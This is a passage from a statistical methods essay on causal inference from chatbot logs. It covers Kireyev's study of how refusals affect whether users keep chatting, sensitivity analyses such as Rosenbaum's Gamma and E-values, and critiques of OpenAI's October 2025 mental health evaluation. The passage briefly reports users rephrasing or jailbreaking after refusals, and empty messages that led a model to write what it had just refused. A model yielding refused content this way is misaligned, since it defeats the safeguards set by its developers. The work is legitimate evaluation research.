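Kireyev kept 13 of the 19 groups for his main results. Each of the 13 had at least 500 refusals, enough usable information after weighting, and a confidence interval no more than 12 percentage points wide.

### What users did after a refusal

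In seven of the 13 groups, refusals significantly reduced the share of users who continued. The reductions ranged from 17.4 percentage points for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to 2.9 points for GPT-4o in the risky sample. In the other six groups, the confidence interval included zero. Adjustment often changed the estimate a lot. For Koala-13b, it shrank the raw gap from 21 points to 3.

The effect fell from 17.4 points to 13.4 in the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 9.8 in the January 2024 version. In the first two versions, refusals cut continuation roughly in half. Short refusals seemed to reduce continuation more than long ones. In the November version, continuation fell by 16.6 points after short refusals and 9.6 after long ones, although the intervals overlap.

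The same model can also have different effects on different users. GPT-4o's refusals caused a drop of 7.6 points in ordinary WildChat traffic, compared with 2.9 in the risky sample. A developer could not safely assume that either figure would hold for its own service.

Kireyev also repeated the analysis using only WildGuard's labels. Six of the seven significant effects remained significant, but the effect for Vicuna-13b shrank from 7.1 points to 1.8 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. These intervals assume that conversations are independent, so they are probably too narrow.

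Users who continue a conversation after a refusal aren't necessarily satisfied, since some are still trying to get what the model refused them. Kireyev had a model classify what users wrote when they continued after a refusal. Excluding empty messages, 58% repeated or rephrased the request and another 20% tried to get around the refusal, for example with a jailbreak. After an answer, only 6.5% of the messages that continued the conversation were attempts of that kind.

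### Rosenbaum's Gamma

Two closely matched prompts may still differ in some way that affects the chance of refusal. A sensitivity analysis developed by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum limits this difference with a number called Gamma, or Γ. Take two conversations with the same recorded variables, and let π₁ and π₂ be their true chances of refusal. The analyst assumes that

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\le\frac{\pi_1/(1-\pi_1)}{\pi_2/(1-\pi_2)}\le\Gamma$$

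If Γ is 1, both conversations have the same chance of refusal, as they should when the prompts and settings are identical. If Γ is 2, the odds can differ by up to a factor of two, so one conversation might have a 50% chance and the other a 33% chance.

Hasegawa and Small (2017), in *Sensitivity analysis for matched pair analysis of binary data*, explain how to test for an effect under this assumption when the outcome is yes or no. Only pairs in which one user continued and the other left are informative. If refusals have no effect, the same user in each of these pairs would have left no matter which of the two the model refused. If both users were equally likely to be refused, the refused user would be the one who left in about half of these pairs. With hidden bias, the probability that the refused user is the one who left could be as high as Γ/(1 + Γ).

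Suppose there are 300 such pairs, and in 200 of them the refused user left while the answered user stayed. If Γ is 1, we would expect 150, and the probability of getting 200 or more by chance is less than one in ten million. If Γ is 1.5, the probability that the refused user is the one who left can be as high as 60% in each pair. We would then expect up to 180, and the probability of 200 or more could be as high as about 1%. This limit reaches 5% when Γ is about 1.6, so hidden differences that changed the odds of refusal by more than that factor could explain the result.

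More data raises this figure, but only up to a point. The table keeps the two-to-one split and changes the number of pairs.

| Pairs with different outcomes | Pairs in which only the answered user stayed | Largest Γ at which the result is still significant |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 200 | 1.62 |
| 3,000 | 2,000 | 1.88 |
| 30,000 | 20,000 | 1.96 |
| 3 million | 2 million | 2.00 |

The limit is 2 because unmeasured confounding with a Γ of 2 can produce a two-to-one split even when refusals have no effect. Statisticians call this limit the design sensitivity. *Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies with Continuous Exposures and Binary Outcomes* (2024) explains that, with a large enough sample, the test will almost certainly detect the effect if the analyst assumes a Γ below the limit, and almost certainly miss it if the assumed Γ is above the limit. The limit depends on the population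 and the test, not on the sample size.

Better pairs can raise the limit. *A Pilot Design for Observational Studies* (2019) discusses the advantage of matching people who would have had similar outcomes anyway. Suppose half of the users are keen, and 90% of them continue after an answer and 60% after a refusal. The other half are casual, and 30% of them continue after an answer and 10% after a refusal. If the analyst pairs users without regard to type, the informative pairs split 2.8 to 1. Pairing users of the same type raises this to 4.8 to 1, although the effect of refusals is the same. A service that records how long each user's conversations normally last could use that record to make better pairs.

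Γ also depends little on the size of the effect. If the 300 informative pairs came from 500 pairs in all, refusals would appear to reduce continuation by 20 points. If they came from 50,000, the apparent reduction would be only 0.2 points, but Γ would be the same. A safety measure for a rare harm can therefore have a high Γ even if it prevents very few incidents.

### Worst cases and average cases

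Rosenbaum's analysis is pessimistic in that it allows the hidden bias to be as bad as Γ permits in every pair. In practice, some pairs might have an extreme bias while most have none. For example, one prompt might contain a phrase that always makes the model refuse.

Hasegawa and Small show that, for yes/no outcomes, an analyst can interpret Γ as a limit on the average bias instead. Suppose the person who left was certain to be the refused one in 30 of the 300 pairs and had an even chance of it in the other 270. No finite Γ would cover those 30 pairs, but the average probability across all 300 is 55%, which corresponds to a Γ of about 1.2. A result that holds for Γ up to 1.6 would therefore still hold under this bias.

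*Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (2026) relaxes the worst case differently, by letting the hidden factor depart at random from the most damaging pattern. In one version, if each conversation has a 10% chance of departing from that pattern, the large-sample limit on Γ for a two-to-one split rises from 2 to about 2.4, but the analyst then has to justify the 10% as well as Γ.

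### Why a high Gamma can mislead

Kireyev treats a Γ of 3 or more as strong evidence. Six of his 13 main groups reached this level, and the highest Γ was 6.34. The table shows the matched estimate that each Γ applies to, next to the AIPW estimate for the same group.

| Group | Γ | Variables used for matching | Matched estimate (points) | AIPW estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 6.34 | Embedding and risk score | −30.6 | −17.4 |
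| GPT-4o-mini, ordinary traffic | 4.94 | Risk score only | −13.1 | −1.0 |
| Vicuna-33b | 4.22 | Risk score only | −32.8 | −11.9 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, November 2023 | 3.31 | Embedding and risk score | −11.9 | −13.4 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary traffic | 3.21 | Embedding and risk score | −8.0 | −7.6 |
| Koala-13b | 3.13 | Risk score only | −16.0 | −3.1 |

Three of the six values come from a cruder design that matched prompts on the risk score alone. In one pair, the refused prompt asks for code to destroy the world and the answered prompt is an exam question about facial nerves. The AIPW estimates for GPT-4o-mini and Koala-13b are not clearly different from zero. Most of the difference that produced their high Γ values seems to have come from the prompts' topics.

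For GPT-4o-mini, a Γ of 4.94 implies that a hidden confounder would have to change the odds of refusal almost fivefold to explain the matched result. The content of the prompt, which this design did not account for, apparently explained most of it. An analyst with only the risk score might have considered such a strong confounder implausible.

Comparing Γ across subjects is just as risky. Hasegawa and Small report that the conclusion of a study of heavy smoking and lung cancer held up to a Γ of about 6, slightly less than GPT-4's 6.34. The smoking result is still far more convincing because other evidence supports it. *A Pilot Design for Observational Studies* warns that Γ describes how much hidden bias it would take to change a conclusion, not how much there is. Low values can also mislead. Kireyev points out that a Γ near 1 often just means there were few informative pairs.

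The table's most convincing results are for the November GPT-4-Turbo and for GPT-4o, where the two methods roughly agree and the matching used the embeddings.

### From an odds limit to an interval

Γ shows whether a finding could survive a certain amount of bias, but it does not directly give a range for the average effect. A related method, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006 and statisticians now call the marginal sensitivity model, does. It limits how far a conversation's true odds of refusal can be from the odds predicted by its recorded variables X:

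$$\frac{1}{\Lambda}\le\frac{\text{odds of refusal given }X\text{ and the hidden factors}}{\text{odds of refusal given }X}\le\Lambda$$

Rosenbaum's Γ compares the odds for two conversations that have the same recorded variables but different hidden ones (Tan 2022, *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding*). Λ compares a conversation's true odds with the odds predicted from its recorded variables. If two conversations have odds within a factor of Λ of the same prediction, their odds can differ from each other by up to a factor of Λ², so a Λ of 2 allows as much difference between them as a Γ of 4.

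Dorn, Guo and Kallus (2021), in *Doubly-Valid/Doubly-Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding*, derive the resulting interval. Suppose a model refuses 20% of prompts of a certain kind, and 30% of the refused users continue, compared with 40% of the others. We don't know how many of the other users would have continued after a refusal. Bayes' theorem turns the limit on the odds into a limit on how different the two groups' outcomes could be under the same conditions. If the observed rate in one group is μ, the unobserved rate in the other lies

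$$\text{from}\quad\max\{\mu/\Lambda,\;1-\Lambda(1-\mu)\}\quad\text{to}\quad\min\{\Lambda\mu,\;1-(1-\mu)/\Lambda\}$$

In other words, neither the share who continue nor the share who leave can change by more than a factor of Λ.

With Λ at 1.25, between 24% and 37.5% of the answered users would have continued after a refusal. If the model had refused everyone, the overall rate would have been between 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 24 = 25.2% and 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 37.5 = 36%. If it had refused no one, the same calculation puts the rate between 38.4% and 42%. The average effect is therefore between 25.2 − 42 = −16.8 points and 36 − 38.4 = −2.4 points.

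| Λ | Continuation if the model refused everyone | Continuation if it refused no one | Average effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 40% | −10 |
| 1.25 | 25.2% to 36% | 38.4% to 42% | −16.8 to −2.4 |
| 1.33 | 24% to 38% | 38% to 42.7% | −18.7 to 0 |
| 1.5 | 22% to 42% | 37.3% to 44% | −22 to 4.7 |
| No limit | 6% to 86% | 32% to 52% | −46 to 54 |

These are ignorance intervals. The first row gives the usual estimate and the last gives Manski's worst-case bounds. If there are several kinds of prompt, the analyst repeats this calculation for each kind and averages the results. Dorn and colleagues then add a margin for sampling error at each end. For yes/no outcomes, the method needs only the predictions that AIPW already uses.

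Tan points out that the interval is narrower when the recorded variables predict the outcome well, which is also true of the method that Young and Dillon used. For example, if nobody who sends a certain kind of prompt ever continues after an answer, then μ is zero, and so are both limits on the unobserved rate.

Like Γ, the bound Λ must hold for every conversation. *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* (2022) replaces it with a limit on the average strength of confounding, which can give narrower intervals. An average limit seems to suit chat prompts better, because a few unusual phrases might have a very large effect on refusal.

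### Near-identical prompts are not identical

In one pair with a similarity of 0.90, both prompts ask the model to fill in a template with something unpleasant to say. The refused prompt is about cursing at the neighbours, and the answered one is about destroying somebody's house. They count as close paraphrases by embedding similarity, but the requests are different, and a model might well be more likely to refuse one than the other.

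Such differences cause bias only if they are also related to whether users continue, and there is some reason to expect that they are. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied about 140,000 chatbot sessions from 7,955 users and found that people quickly settle into personal ways of writing to a chatbot. Users' early exploration was strongly correlated with both the phrases they kept using and whether they came back. The curt, demanding wording mentioned earlier, which an embedding could miss, may be one of these habits.

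Kireyev tested this by keeping only pairs of prompts that were almost word-for-word copies, with a similarity of at least 0.99. For the November GPT-4-Turbo, the estimate hardly changed, from −11.9 points to −11.7. This is probably the study's best evidence that refusals make some users stop. For the January version, the near-copies gave an estimate of −3.3 points, not clearly different from zero, whereas the AIPW estimate was −9.8. The near-copies may be a different kind of prompt, but the −9.8 estimate depends much more on the statistical adjustment.

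He also checked whether the results reflected changes over time. The November version refused 8.4% of risky prompts in November 2023 and 25.4% the following March. Adding the date to the recorded variables changed the estimates for the three largest WildChat groups by at most 0.13 points. LMSYS-Chat-1M has no dates, so he couldn't run the same check there. Its users could also change the temperature, and the release doesn't include the settings they chose. Almost every WildChat conversation ran at the same temperature.

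Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, propose recording the randomness in a model's replies. They call each interaction a "micro experiment", because the system could have shown that user something else. For each conversation, the service would store one alternative reply that the user never saw, and how likely it was relative to the reply sent. The analyst then keeps the conversations in which one reply was a refusal and the other an answer. If the two replies were equally likely to be shown, users who saw the refusal and users who saw the answer were alike on average, even in ways the logs don't record. If the chances were unequal but known, weighting corrects for this.

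This approach needs no embedding and no assumed limit on hidden confounding, because the analyst knows how chance assigned the replies. Some model providers supply the necessary probabilities. Where they don't, the analyst can estimate them by rerunning the logged prompt several times with the same model and settings as in the original conversation. Athey and colleagues suggest checking the estimates against actual refusals. For example, the model should have refused in about 30% of the conversations where the estimated chance of refusal was 30%.

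### Users who try again

Repeat users cause a different problem. In the November GPT-4-Turbo group, 93% of the conversations came from addresses that appeared more than once. Kireyev allowed for this by treating each address as a cluster when he calculated the WildChat confidence intervals.

This mattered most for GPT-3.5-turbo, the only group in which refusals appeared to make users noticeably more likely to continue. The AIPW estimate was +8.2 points. Treating the 29,936 conversations as independent gave an interval from 6.0 to 10.3, but clustering widened it to between −5.9 and 22.2. The standard error became 6.55 times as large, so the log was about as informative as 700 independent conversations.

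Kireyev traced the apparent increase to persistent users. In this group, 78% of non-empty messages after a refusal repeated the request or tried to get around the refusal. Another sign of persistence was that 41% of all messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message makes the model reply again, and a spot check found that the new reply often contained what the model had just refused to write.

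He then formed new pairs in which the two conversations had to come from different addresses. The matched estimate had been +7.0 points, close to the AIPW figure of +8.2. With the new pairs it fell to +1.9, with an interval from −3.5 to 7.3. Some of this change may be chance, because the intervals overlap. The conversations within each new pair were also less similar, and there were about half as many pairs. But little evidence remains that GPT-3.5-turbo's refusals encouraged people in general to keep chatting.

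The same restriction had the opposite effect on the GPT-4-Turbo results. The estimated fall grew from 11.9 points to 27.6 for the November version and from 3.8 to 10.1 for the January one. Kireyev cautions against comparing the sizes of these estimates directly, since the pairs changed. But such large changes suggest that the results depend on which users are in the comparison, or that the looser matching reintroduced some confounding.

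Repeat users also make the outcome harder to interpret. In one of the study's pairs, the same prompt came from the same address twice in one month. The user abandoned the conversation in which the model refused and continued the one in which it answered. If the refusal came first, the person may have opened a new conversation to try again. The study would count this as leaving, although the user never left the service. With WildChat's timestamps and addresses, an analyst could count any message from the same address within the next hour as continuing, which would help separate people who gave up from people who started again.

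Even if refusals were random, the outcome of one conversation could still affect the next. Clustering widens the confidence interval to allow for similarities between conversations, but it does not correct for the effect of one conversation on another.

### Models that almost always refuse

Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of its risky prompts, more than any other model in the study. Although its 1,608 refusals were more than three times the minimum, Kireyev had to leave it out of the main results because the estimated chance of refusal was above 90% for nearly half of the prompts, so there were few similar conversations in which the model had answered. The AIPW estimate was −24.5 points, with an interval from −36.1 to −12.9. Dropping the prompts with a chance of refusal above 90% or below 10% changed the estimate to −18.0.

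If a model refuses a prompt half the time, 1,000 conversations provide about 500 refusals and 500 answers to compare. If it refuses 99% of the time, they provide only about ten answers, and the analyst needs about 25 times as many conversations for the same precision. Athey and colleagues recommend excluding such cases because the model's response hardly varies by chance.

Labelling errors make the problem worse. If the classifier mislabels 2% of refusals as answers, a log of 1,000 responses from a model that refuses half the time will contain about ten false answers and 500 real ones. If the model refuses 99% of the time, the log will contain about 20 false answers and ten real ones, so most of the responses labelled as answers will be refusals. A bigger log would contain the same proportion of errors.

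The requests that models refuse most consistently are often the ones that matter most for safety. In Larsen's results for Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the 112 requests involving copyright got inconsistent replies (fewer than 16 of the 20 replies fell into the same category), compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. A developer could therefore use chance variation to study how people react when a chatbot refuses to reproduce song lyrics, but would learn almost nothing from it about the effect of refusing someone who asks about self-harm. For those requests, the developer needs another source of variation, such as a change in the model's policy.

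## ChatGPT's October 2025 mental health update: comparing before and after

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. The update covered signs of psychosis or mania, talk of suicide or self-harm, and emotional dependence on the chatbot. More than 170 clinicians helped. Later that month, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that undesired responses had fallen by 65% to 80%.

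### What OpenAI measured

That range describes production traffic, meaning real conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI also gave ratings by clinicians and scores on difficult test conversations.

| | Psychosis, mania and similar | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users affected in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages affected | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired responses, production traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
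| Fall in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, clinicians' ratings | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Compliant responses on hard tests, previous GPT-5 and new | 27% and 92% | 77% and 91% | 50% and 97% |

The baseline for the production figures is the GPT-5 version OpenAI released on 15 August. OpenAI counts a response as undesired if it does not fully comply with the company's written guides to good behaviour, so the term covers minor lapses as well as dangerous advice. The measured outcome is therefore response quality, not harm to users.

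OpenAI did not publish the rates behind these percentages. Drops from 30% to 10.5% and from 1% to 0.35% are both 65% reductions, but the first prevents 30 times as many undesired responses. OpenAI also did not report the number of conversations, their dates, any margin of error, or whether the analysis adjusted for changes in who was using ChatGPT. For self-harm, OpenAI attributes the reduction to extra safeguards as well as the new model, so that figure is not an estimate of the new model's effect alone.

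The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, so their ratings can't show what changed between August and October. The ratings are also less precise than they look, because each topic's sample size seems to include both models' responses. The three sizes (677, 630 and 507) add up to the "more than 1,800" responses the clinicians reviewed. If half of the 677 came from each model, and 40% of GPT-4o's responses were undesired, the 95% confidence interval around the 39% fall would run from about 23% to 51%.

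Pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Such disagreement can hide part of an improvement. Suppose each clinician misjudges 15% of responses, independently and in both directions. Pairs would then agree about 75% of the time. If the true rate of undesirable responses fell from 40% to 20%, the measured rate would fall from 43% to 29%, a reduction of about a third instead of half.

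In the hard tests, both versions responded to the same conversations, so a change in users cannot explain the difference in results, whereas it could with production traffic. Language models graded the responses. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

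Choosing cases in this way favours a new model. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of conversations, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made up only of the first model's failures, the first would score 0% and the second 90%, although they are equally good. OpenAI's selection was less extreme, since the August version still passed 27% of the mental health test, but part of the rise to 92% may be due to which cases OpenAI chose.

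### What else could have changed

The production figures don't have this problem, but they compare different conversations from different weeks. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026), a study of how model updates affect usage, lists marketing, media coverage and seasonal demand as things that often change at the same time as a model. Any of these could bring different people to ChatGPT or change what they write about. For example, if many worried people with mild problems started using ChatGPT, the average severity of the conversations would fall, and the rate of undesired responses would probably fall too.

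OpenAI also began sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, which changed the mix of conversations each model received. The comparison would understate the improvement if the conversations sent to the default model were unusually difficult, and overstate it if they were unusually easy. OpenAI also added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. Its models have been less reliable in long conversations, so shorter sessions could reduce undesired responses even if the model had stayed the same. That would be a real benefit, but a developer who copied only the new training would not get it.

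The remaining possibility is that OpenAI changed how it finds the sensitive conversations, or how it grades the responses, between August and October. OpenAI warns that because these conversations are so rare, even small differences in measurement can significantly affect the numbers. It adds that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones because its tools evolve.

### How much rarer severe conversations would have to be

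Cornfield's argument about smoking and lung cancer also works for an update. Suppose the update did nothing, and each conversation is either severe or not, which the log doesn't record. The model gives undesired responses at a rate of r₁ in severe conversations and at a lower rate, r₀, in the others, both before and after the update. If the share of severe conversations was s_before and is now s_after, then

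$$\frac{\text{rate before}}{\text{rate after}}=\frac{r_0+(r_1-r_0)\,s_{before}}{r_0+(r_1-r_0)\,s_{after}}\le\frac{s_{before}}{s_{after}}$$

The inequality holds because adding the same positive number, here r₀, to the top and bottom of a fraction greater than 1 brings it closer to 1.

After a 65% fall, the old rate is about 2.9 times the new one (1/0.35). A drop in severe conversations could explain the whole fall only if they were at least 2.9 times as common before the update as after it. For an 80% fall, they would have to have been at least 5 times as common.

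The same reasoning sets a minimum for the effect of severity on the responses. The old rate cannot be higher than r₁ and the new rate cannot be lower than r₀, so r₁ must be at least 2.9 times r₀, or at least 5 times for the 80% fall. *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2014) states the classical condition in this two-part form for a yes/no confounder.

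These are minimum values. A factor of exactly 2.9 would be enough only if the other conversations never produced an undesired response. For example, if the rates of undesired responses are 20% in severe conversations and 1% in the rest, and half of the conversations were severe before the update, the severe share would have to drop to 14%, making severe conversations 3.6 times rarer.

The condition also holds with more than two levels of severity. At least one level would have to become 2.9 times rarer because, as Arah explains, a ratio of weighted averages cannot exceed the largest of the individual ratios.

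The people writing to ChatGPT are unlikely to have changed this much within a few weeks, so a change in users probably does not explain the whole fall. A new routing rule is a more plausible cause, because it could change the mix of conversations overnight.

### E-values

Cornfield's condition treats the two links separately. A confounder that only just met both conditions would not be strong enough, because its effect depends on the two together. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derive the largest factor by which hidden confounding can distort a ratio of two rates:

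$$B=\frac{a\,b}{a+b-1}$$

In this example, a is how many times rarer severe conversations became, and b is how many times more often they produce undesired responses than other conversations. B must be at least 2.9 to explain all of a 65% fall and at least 5 to explain all of an 80% fall. The table shows the smallest sufficient b for each of several values of a.

| Severe conversations became rarer by a factor of | b needed to explain a 65% fall | b needed to explain an 80% fall |
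|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | impossible |
| 4 | 7.5 | impossible |
| 6 | 4.5 | 25 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 9 |
| 20 | 3.2 | 6.3 |

The E-value summarises this trade-off by assuming that a and b are equal. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, define it as the smallest strength that a hidden confounder would need in both links to explain away a result. If R is the ratio of the two rates, with the larger on top, then

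$$E=R+\sqrt{R(R-1)}$$

The E-value is about 5.2 for the 65% fall and 9.5 for the 80% fall. For comparison, a study in which breastfed children had 0.80 times the usual risk of leukaemia has an E-value of 1.8. The E-value for the end of that study's confidence interval closest to no effect is 1.4, and VanderWeele and Ding think a confounder that strong is not implausible. They recommend always reporting the E-value for that end of the interval, but nobody can calculate it for ChatGPT without a margin of error.

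A confounder as strong as the E-value could explain the result, but might not. In the simple model above, B reaches its maximum only if every conversation was severe before the update. With an E-value of 5.2, the share of severe conversations would then have to drop from 100% to 19% to explain the result. If only half were severe before the update, and severe conversations were still 5.2 times as likely to produce an undesired response, they would have to become about 27 times rarer.

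Much weaker confounding could explain part of the fall. If the true fall was 50% instead of 65%, confounding only has to account for a factor of 1.4, which gives an E-value of 2.2. The E-value of 5.2 for the whole fall is therefore little reassurance to a developer who needs to know the size of the improvement.

### The main criticism of E-values

The E-value is calculated from the observed ratio alone, so any 65% fall has an E-value of 5.2, however careful the study. *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?* (Sjölander and Greenland, 2022) reports that critics agree on this but disagree about which way E-values mislead. Some worry that dozens of weak confounders could together be stronger than a high E-value. Others think E-values make researchers too suspicious, because adjusting for recorded variables often removes much of the bias from unrecorded ones.

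Sjölander and Greenland use data on 288,253 Swedish cancer patients to argue that both can be true. Patients who had taken certain painkillers before their diagnosis were 1.24 times as likely to develop a psychiatric disorder. Adjusting for 14 background variables reduced this to 1.15, which Sjölander and Greenland treated as the true effect. Ignoring all 14 variables therefore caused a bias of only 7%.

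The E-value for the unadjusted result was 1.8. Sjölander and Greenland calculated the actual strength of the 14 variables combined as about 10 for the link with the painkillers and 261 for the link with psychiatric disorders. Both numbers were far above the E-value even though the bias was small, because they depend on the most extreme combinations of the variables, which few patients have.

The same thing would happen with chat logs. If we combine a user's age, language, mood, history and reason for writing, some combinations will surely differ by more than a factor of 5.2 in how common they were before and after the update, and in how often they lead to undesired responses. A hidden confounder that exceeds 5.2 on both measures is therefore plausible, but this alone doesn't show that the bias was large.

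The E-value is more useful when the analyst has a particular confounder in mind. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends naming the likely confounders and comparing the E-value with what is known about their strength. OpenAI could do this for conversation length, but its logs presumably record length, so adjusting for it directly would be better.

*Simple Yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (Peña, 2021) offers an alternative that doesn't require assuming how much rarer severe conversations became. The analyst instead assumes the highest and lowest rates of undesired responses that any type of conversation could have, with or without the update. The 6% ceiling in the filter example was an assumption of this sort. But the resulting interval always includes the possibility of no effect, and calculating it requires the actual rates.

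### Changes in measurement

An E-value covers only confounding. VanderWeele and Ding list measurement error, selection bias and missing data as separate problems, and measurement error seems the most serious of these for OpenAI's figures.

OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages, or 100 in every million, show signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose that estimate is correct and that, in a million messages, a detector finds 90 of the 100 real cases and wrongly flags 100 other messages. If the model responds badly to 20% of the 90 real cases and to none of the false alarms, it gives 18 undesired responses among 190 flagged messages, a rate of 9.5%.

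The company then loosens the detector to miss fewer real cases. It now finds 95 of them but also wrongly flags 500 other messages. The model responds undesirably to 19 of the 595 flagged messages, or 3.2%. The rate has fallen by 66%, although the model hasn't changed. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases, but it doesn't state whether it used the same detector in both periods.

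Grading can mislead even if the company keeps the same grader. Suppose the grader detects 90% of the old model's undesired responses but only 60% of the new model's, because the new model's failures are subtler. A true fall of 47.5% in undesired responses would then look like a fall of 65%. This risk applies here because OpenAI used the same written guides to train the model and to track its performance. Such training could remove the obvious failures that a grader looks for and leave others.

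A developer can check for both problems with fairly little effort by running the same detector over conversations from both periods, then asking clinicians to grade a mixed sample without knowing which version wrote each response. OpenAI's clinicians could have graded responses from the August version this way instead of those from GPT-4o.

### Releasing the update in stages

Better measurement would not remove the differences between the two periods. If the developer releases the update in some countries a month before others, data from the countries still without it show what else changed during that month. The developer could also get a comparison by replaying old conversations through the new model or by withholding the update from a random group of users.

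Suppose the rate of undesired responses falls from 10% to 4% in countries that have the update, and from 9% to 7% in those still waiting for it. The difference-in-differences method subtracts the second change from the first, which gives −6 − (−2) = −4 percentage points. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all 6 points to the update.

The comparison requires parallel trends, meaning that without the update, the rate would have changed by the same number of points in both groups of countries. The groups can have different users and different starting rates. A new detector that the company introduces everywhere on the same day largely cancels out if the starting rates were similar. If one group started at 10% and the other at 5%, a detector that halved both measured rates would look like a 2.5-point effect of the update.

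The trends are rarely exactly parallel. Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, replace this assumption with a limit on how far the trends may diverge, based on how far they diverged before. Let δ_t be the part of the gap between the groups at time t, measured relative to the last period before the update, that has nothing to do with the update. Their main limit is

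$$|\delta_{t+1}-\delta_t|\le\bar M\times(\text{largest such change before the update})$$

If M̄ is 1, the gap can change from one month to the next by no more than its largest monthly change before the update. Suppose that largest change was 0.5 points. The estimate of −4 then becomes an ignorance interval from −4.5 to −3.5. By the second month, the allowed change adds up to 1 point, so an estimate of −4 for that month would become an interval from −5 to −3. The first month's interval reaches zero only once M̄ reaches 8.

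Here the analyst takes the limits from the log's own history, which is an improvement on the ±1.5 points in the filter example. The approach builds on work by Charles Manski and John Pepper on the effects of American laws on carrying guns. The analyst still has to choose M̄, but a safety team can reasonably discuss whether October was more than twice as unusual as any earlier month.

Rambachan and Roth also offer a limit for slow, steady trends. If the updated countries had already been improving by 0.5 points a month compared with the others, extending that trend would reduce the estimated effect from −4 to −3.5. If the monthly improvement could rise or fall by up to 0.3 points from one month to the next, the interval would run from −3.8 to −3.2. A month later it would be three times as wide, because these changes accumulate.

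Sampling error widens all of these intervals. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) explains that they tend to be wider when the earlier differences in trend are uncertain. These conversations are so rare that a small service's earlier months might be too noisy to give useful limits.

Checking past trends also cannot detect a one-time change that coincides with the update. If the company introduced its new routing rule and the updated model in the same countries on the same day, the estimate would include the effect of both, even if the earlier months showed no sign of a problem.

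### Placebo dates

An analyst can repeat the comparison for a date when the model was not updated. If OpenAI compared late August with early September, when the August version was responding in both periods, it should find little change. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* quotes a definition of such placebo tests as checks for an association that should be absent if the study's assumptions hold.

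Vaccine researchers use the same idea when they compare infections among vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the first two weeks after vaccination, before antibodies have formed. Any difference in that period probably comes from bias, such as vaccinated people being quicker to report symptoms. Núñez and Matthews (2025), in *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, point out that this check uses the same outcome as the main analysis, so infections are detected in the same ways in both.

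For a chat service, placebo dates can reveal seasonal changes, gradual shifts in the users and frequent adjustments to the detector. A 65% fall would be weaker evidence that the update worked if the rate often moved by 30% between fortnights without an update, but ordinary drift would be an unlikely explanation if the rate never moved by more than 5%. However, a placebo date in August cannot reveal a change that began on 3 October.

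A test can also miss drift that began before the update. Roth's *Pre-test with Caution* gives an example. Suppose the rate declines steadily and the update has no effect. The analyst makes one comparison before the update and an equally precise one after it. If the decline is just large enough for the first comparison to detect it half the time, the second will wrongly show an effect half the time. With a 95% confidence interval, that error should occur only 5% of the time.

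Passing the test can even be a bad sign, because both comparisons use the last period before the update. If the rate in that period was high by chance, it would hide an earlier decline and exaggerate the fall that followed. Such cases are therefore overrepresented among studies that pass.

Roth ran simulations based on 12 published economics papers, using earlier trends that the usual test would detect only half the time. In the worst case, the 95% interval contained the true effect 24% of the time. In some cases, the bias among results that passed the test was more than twice the average bias across all results. The limits proposed by Rambachan and Roth avoid this problem because they allow for uncertainty about the earlier trend, even when the test detects none.

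### Outcomes the update could not affect

A negative control outcome is one that the update could not have changed but the suspected bias would have. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) requires both conditions. Otherwise, the outcome may change because of the update, or may stay the same however large the bias is.

A good control is hard to find among ChatGPT's other responses because the October version also changed in areas that have little to do with mental health. On OpenAI's fixed tests, the share of acceptable responses to sexually exploitative requests rose from 78.5% to 91.0%, so that topic fails the first condition. The share for extremism hardly changed, from 93.3% to 92.5%, so extremism could serve as a control. If undesired responses about extremism had fallen by half in production traffic, the analyst would suspect the grader or some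 other general change. But people who write about extremism are not the people who write in distress, so this control could easily miss a change in the second group.

The first message a person ever sends to ChatGPT is a better control because it comes before any response. If the share of these messages that mention a suicide plan dropped sharply in October, either the users or the detector had changed. However, new users may differ from regular users, whose messages are a poor control because earlier responses may have influenced them.

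To check the grader, the developer could regrade the same stored responses. Because the responses have not changed, any change in their scores comes from the grader. This check meets the requirement, emphasised by Núñez and Matthews, that a control be detected in the same ways as the main outcome. They criticise a study of a drug's effect on potassium levels for using broken bones as a control. High potassium usually shows up only in a blood test, whereas people with a fracture seek care anyway, so the control could not reveal whether some patients had more tests. Regrading old responses cannot show whether the grader misses the new model's subtler failures.

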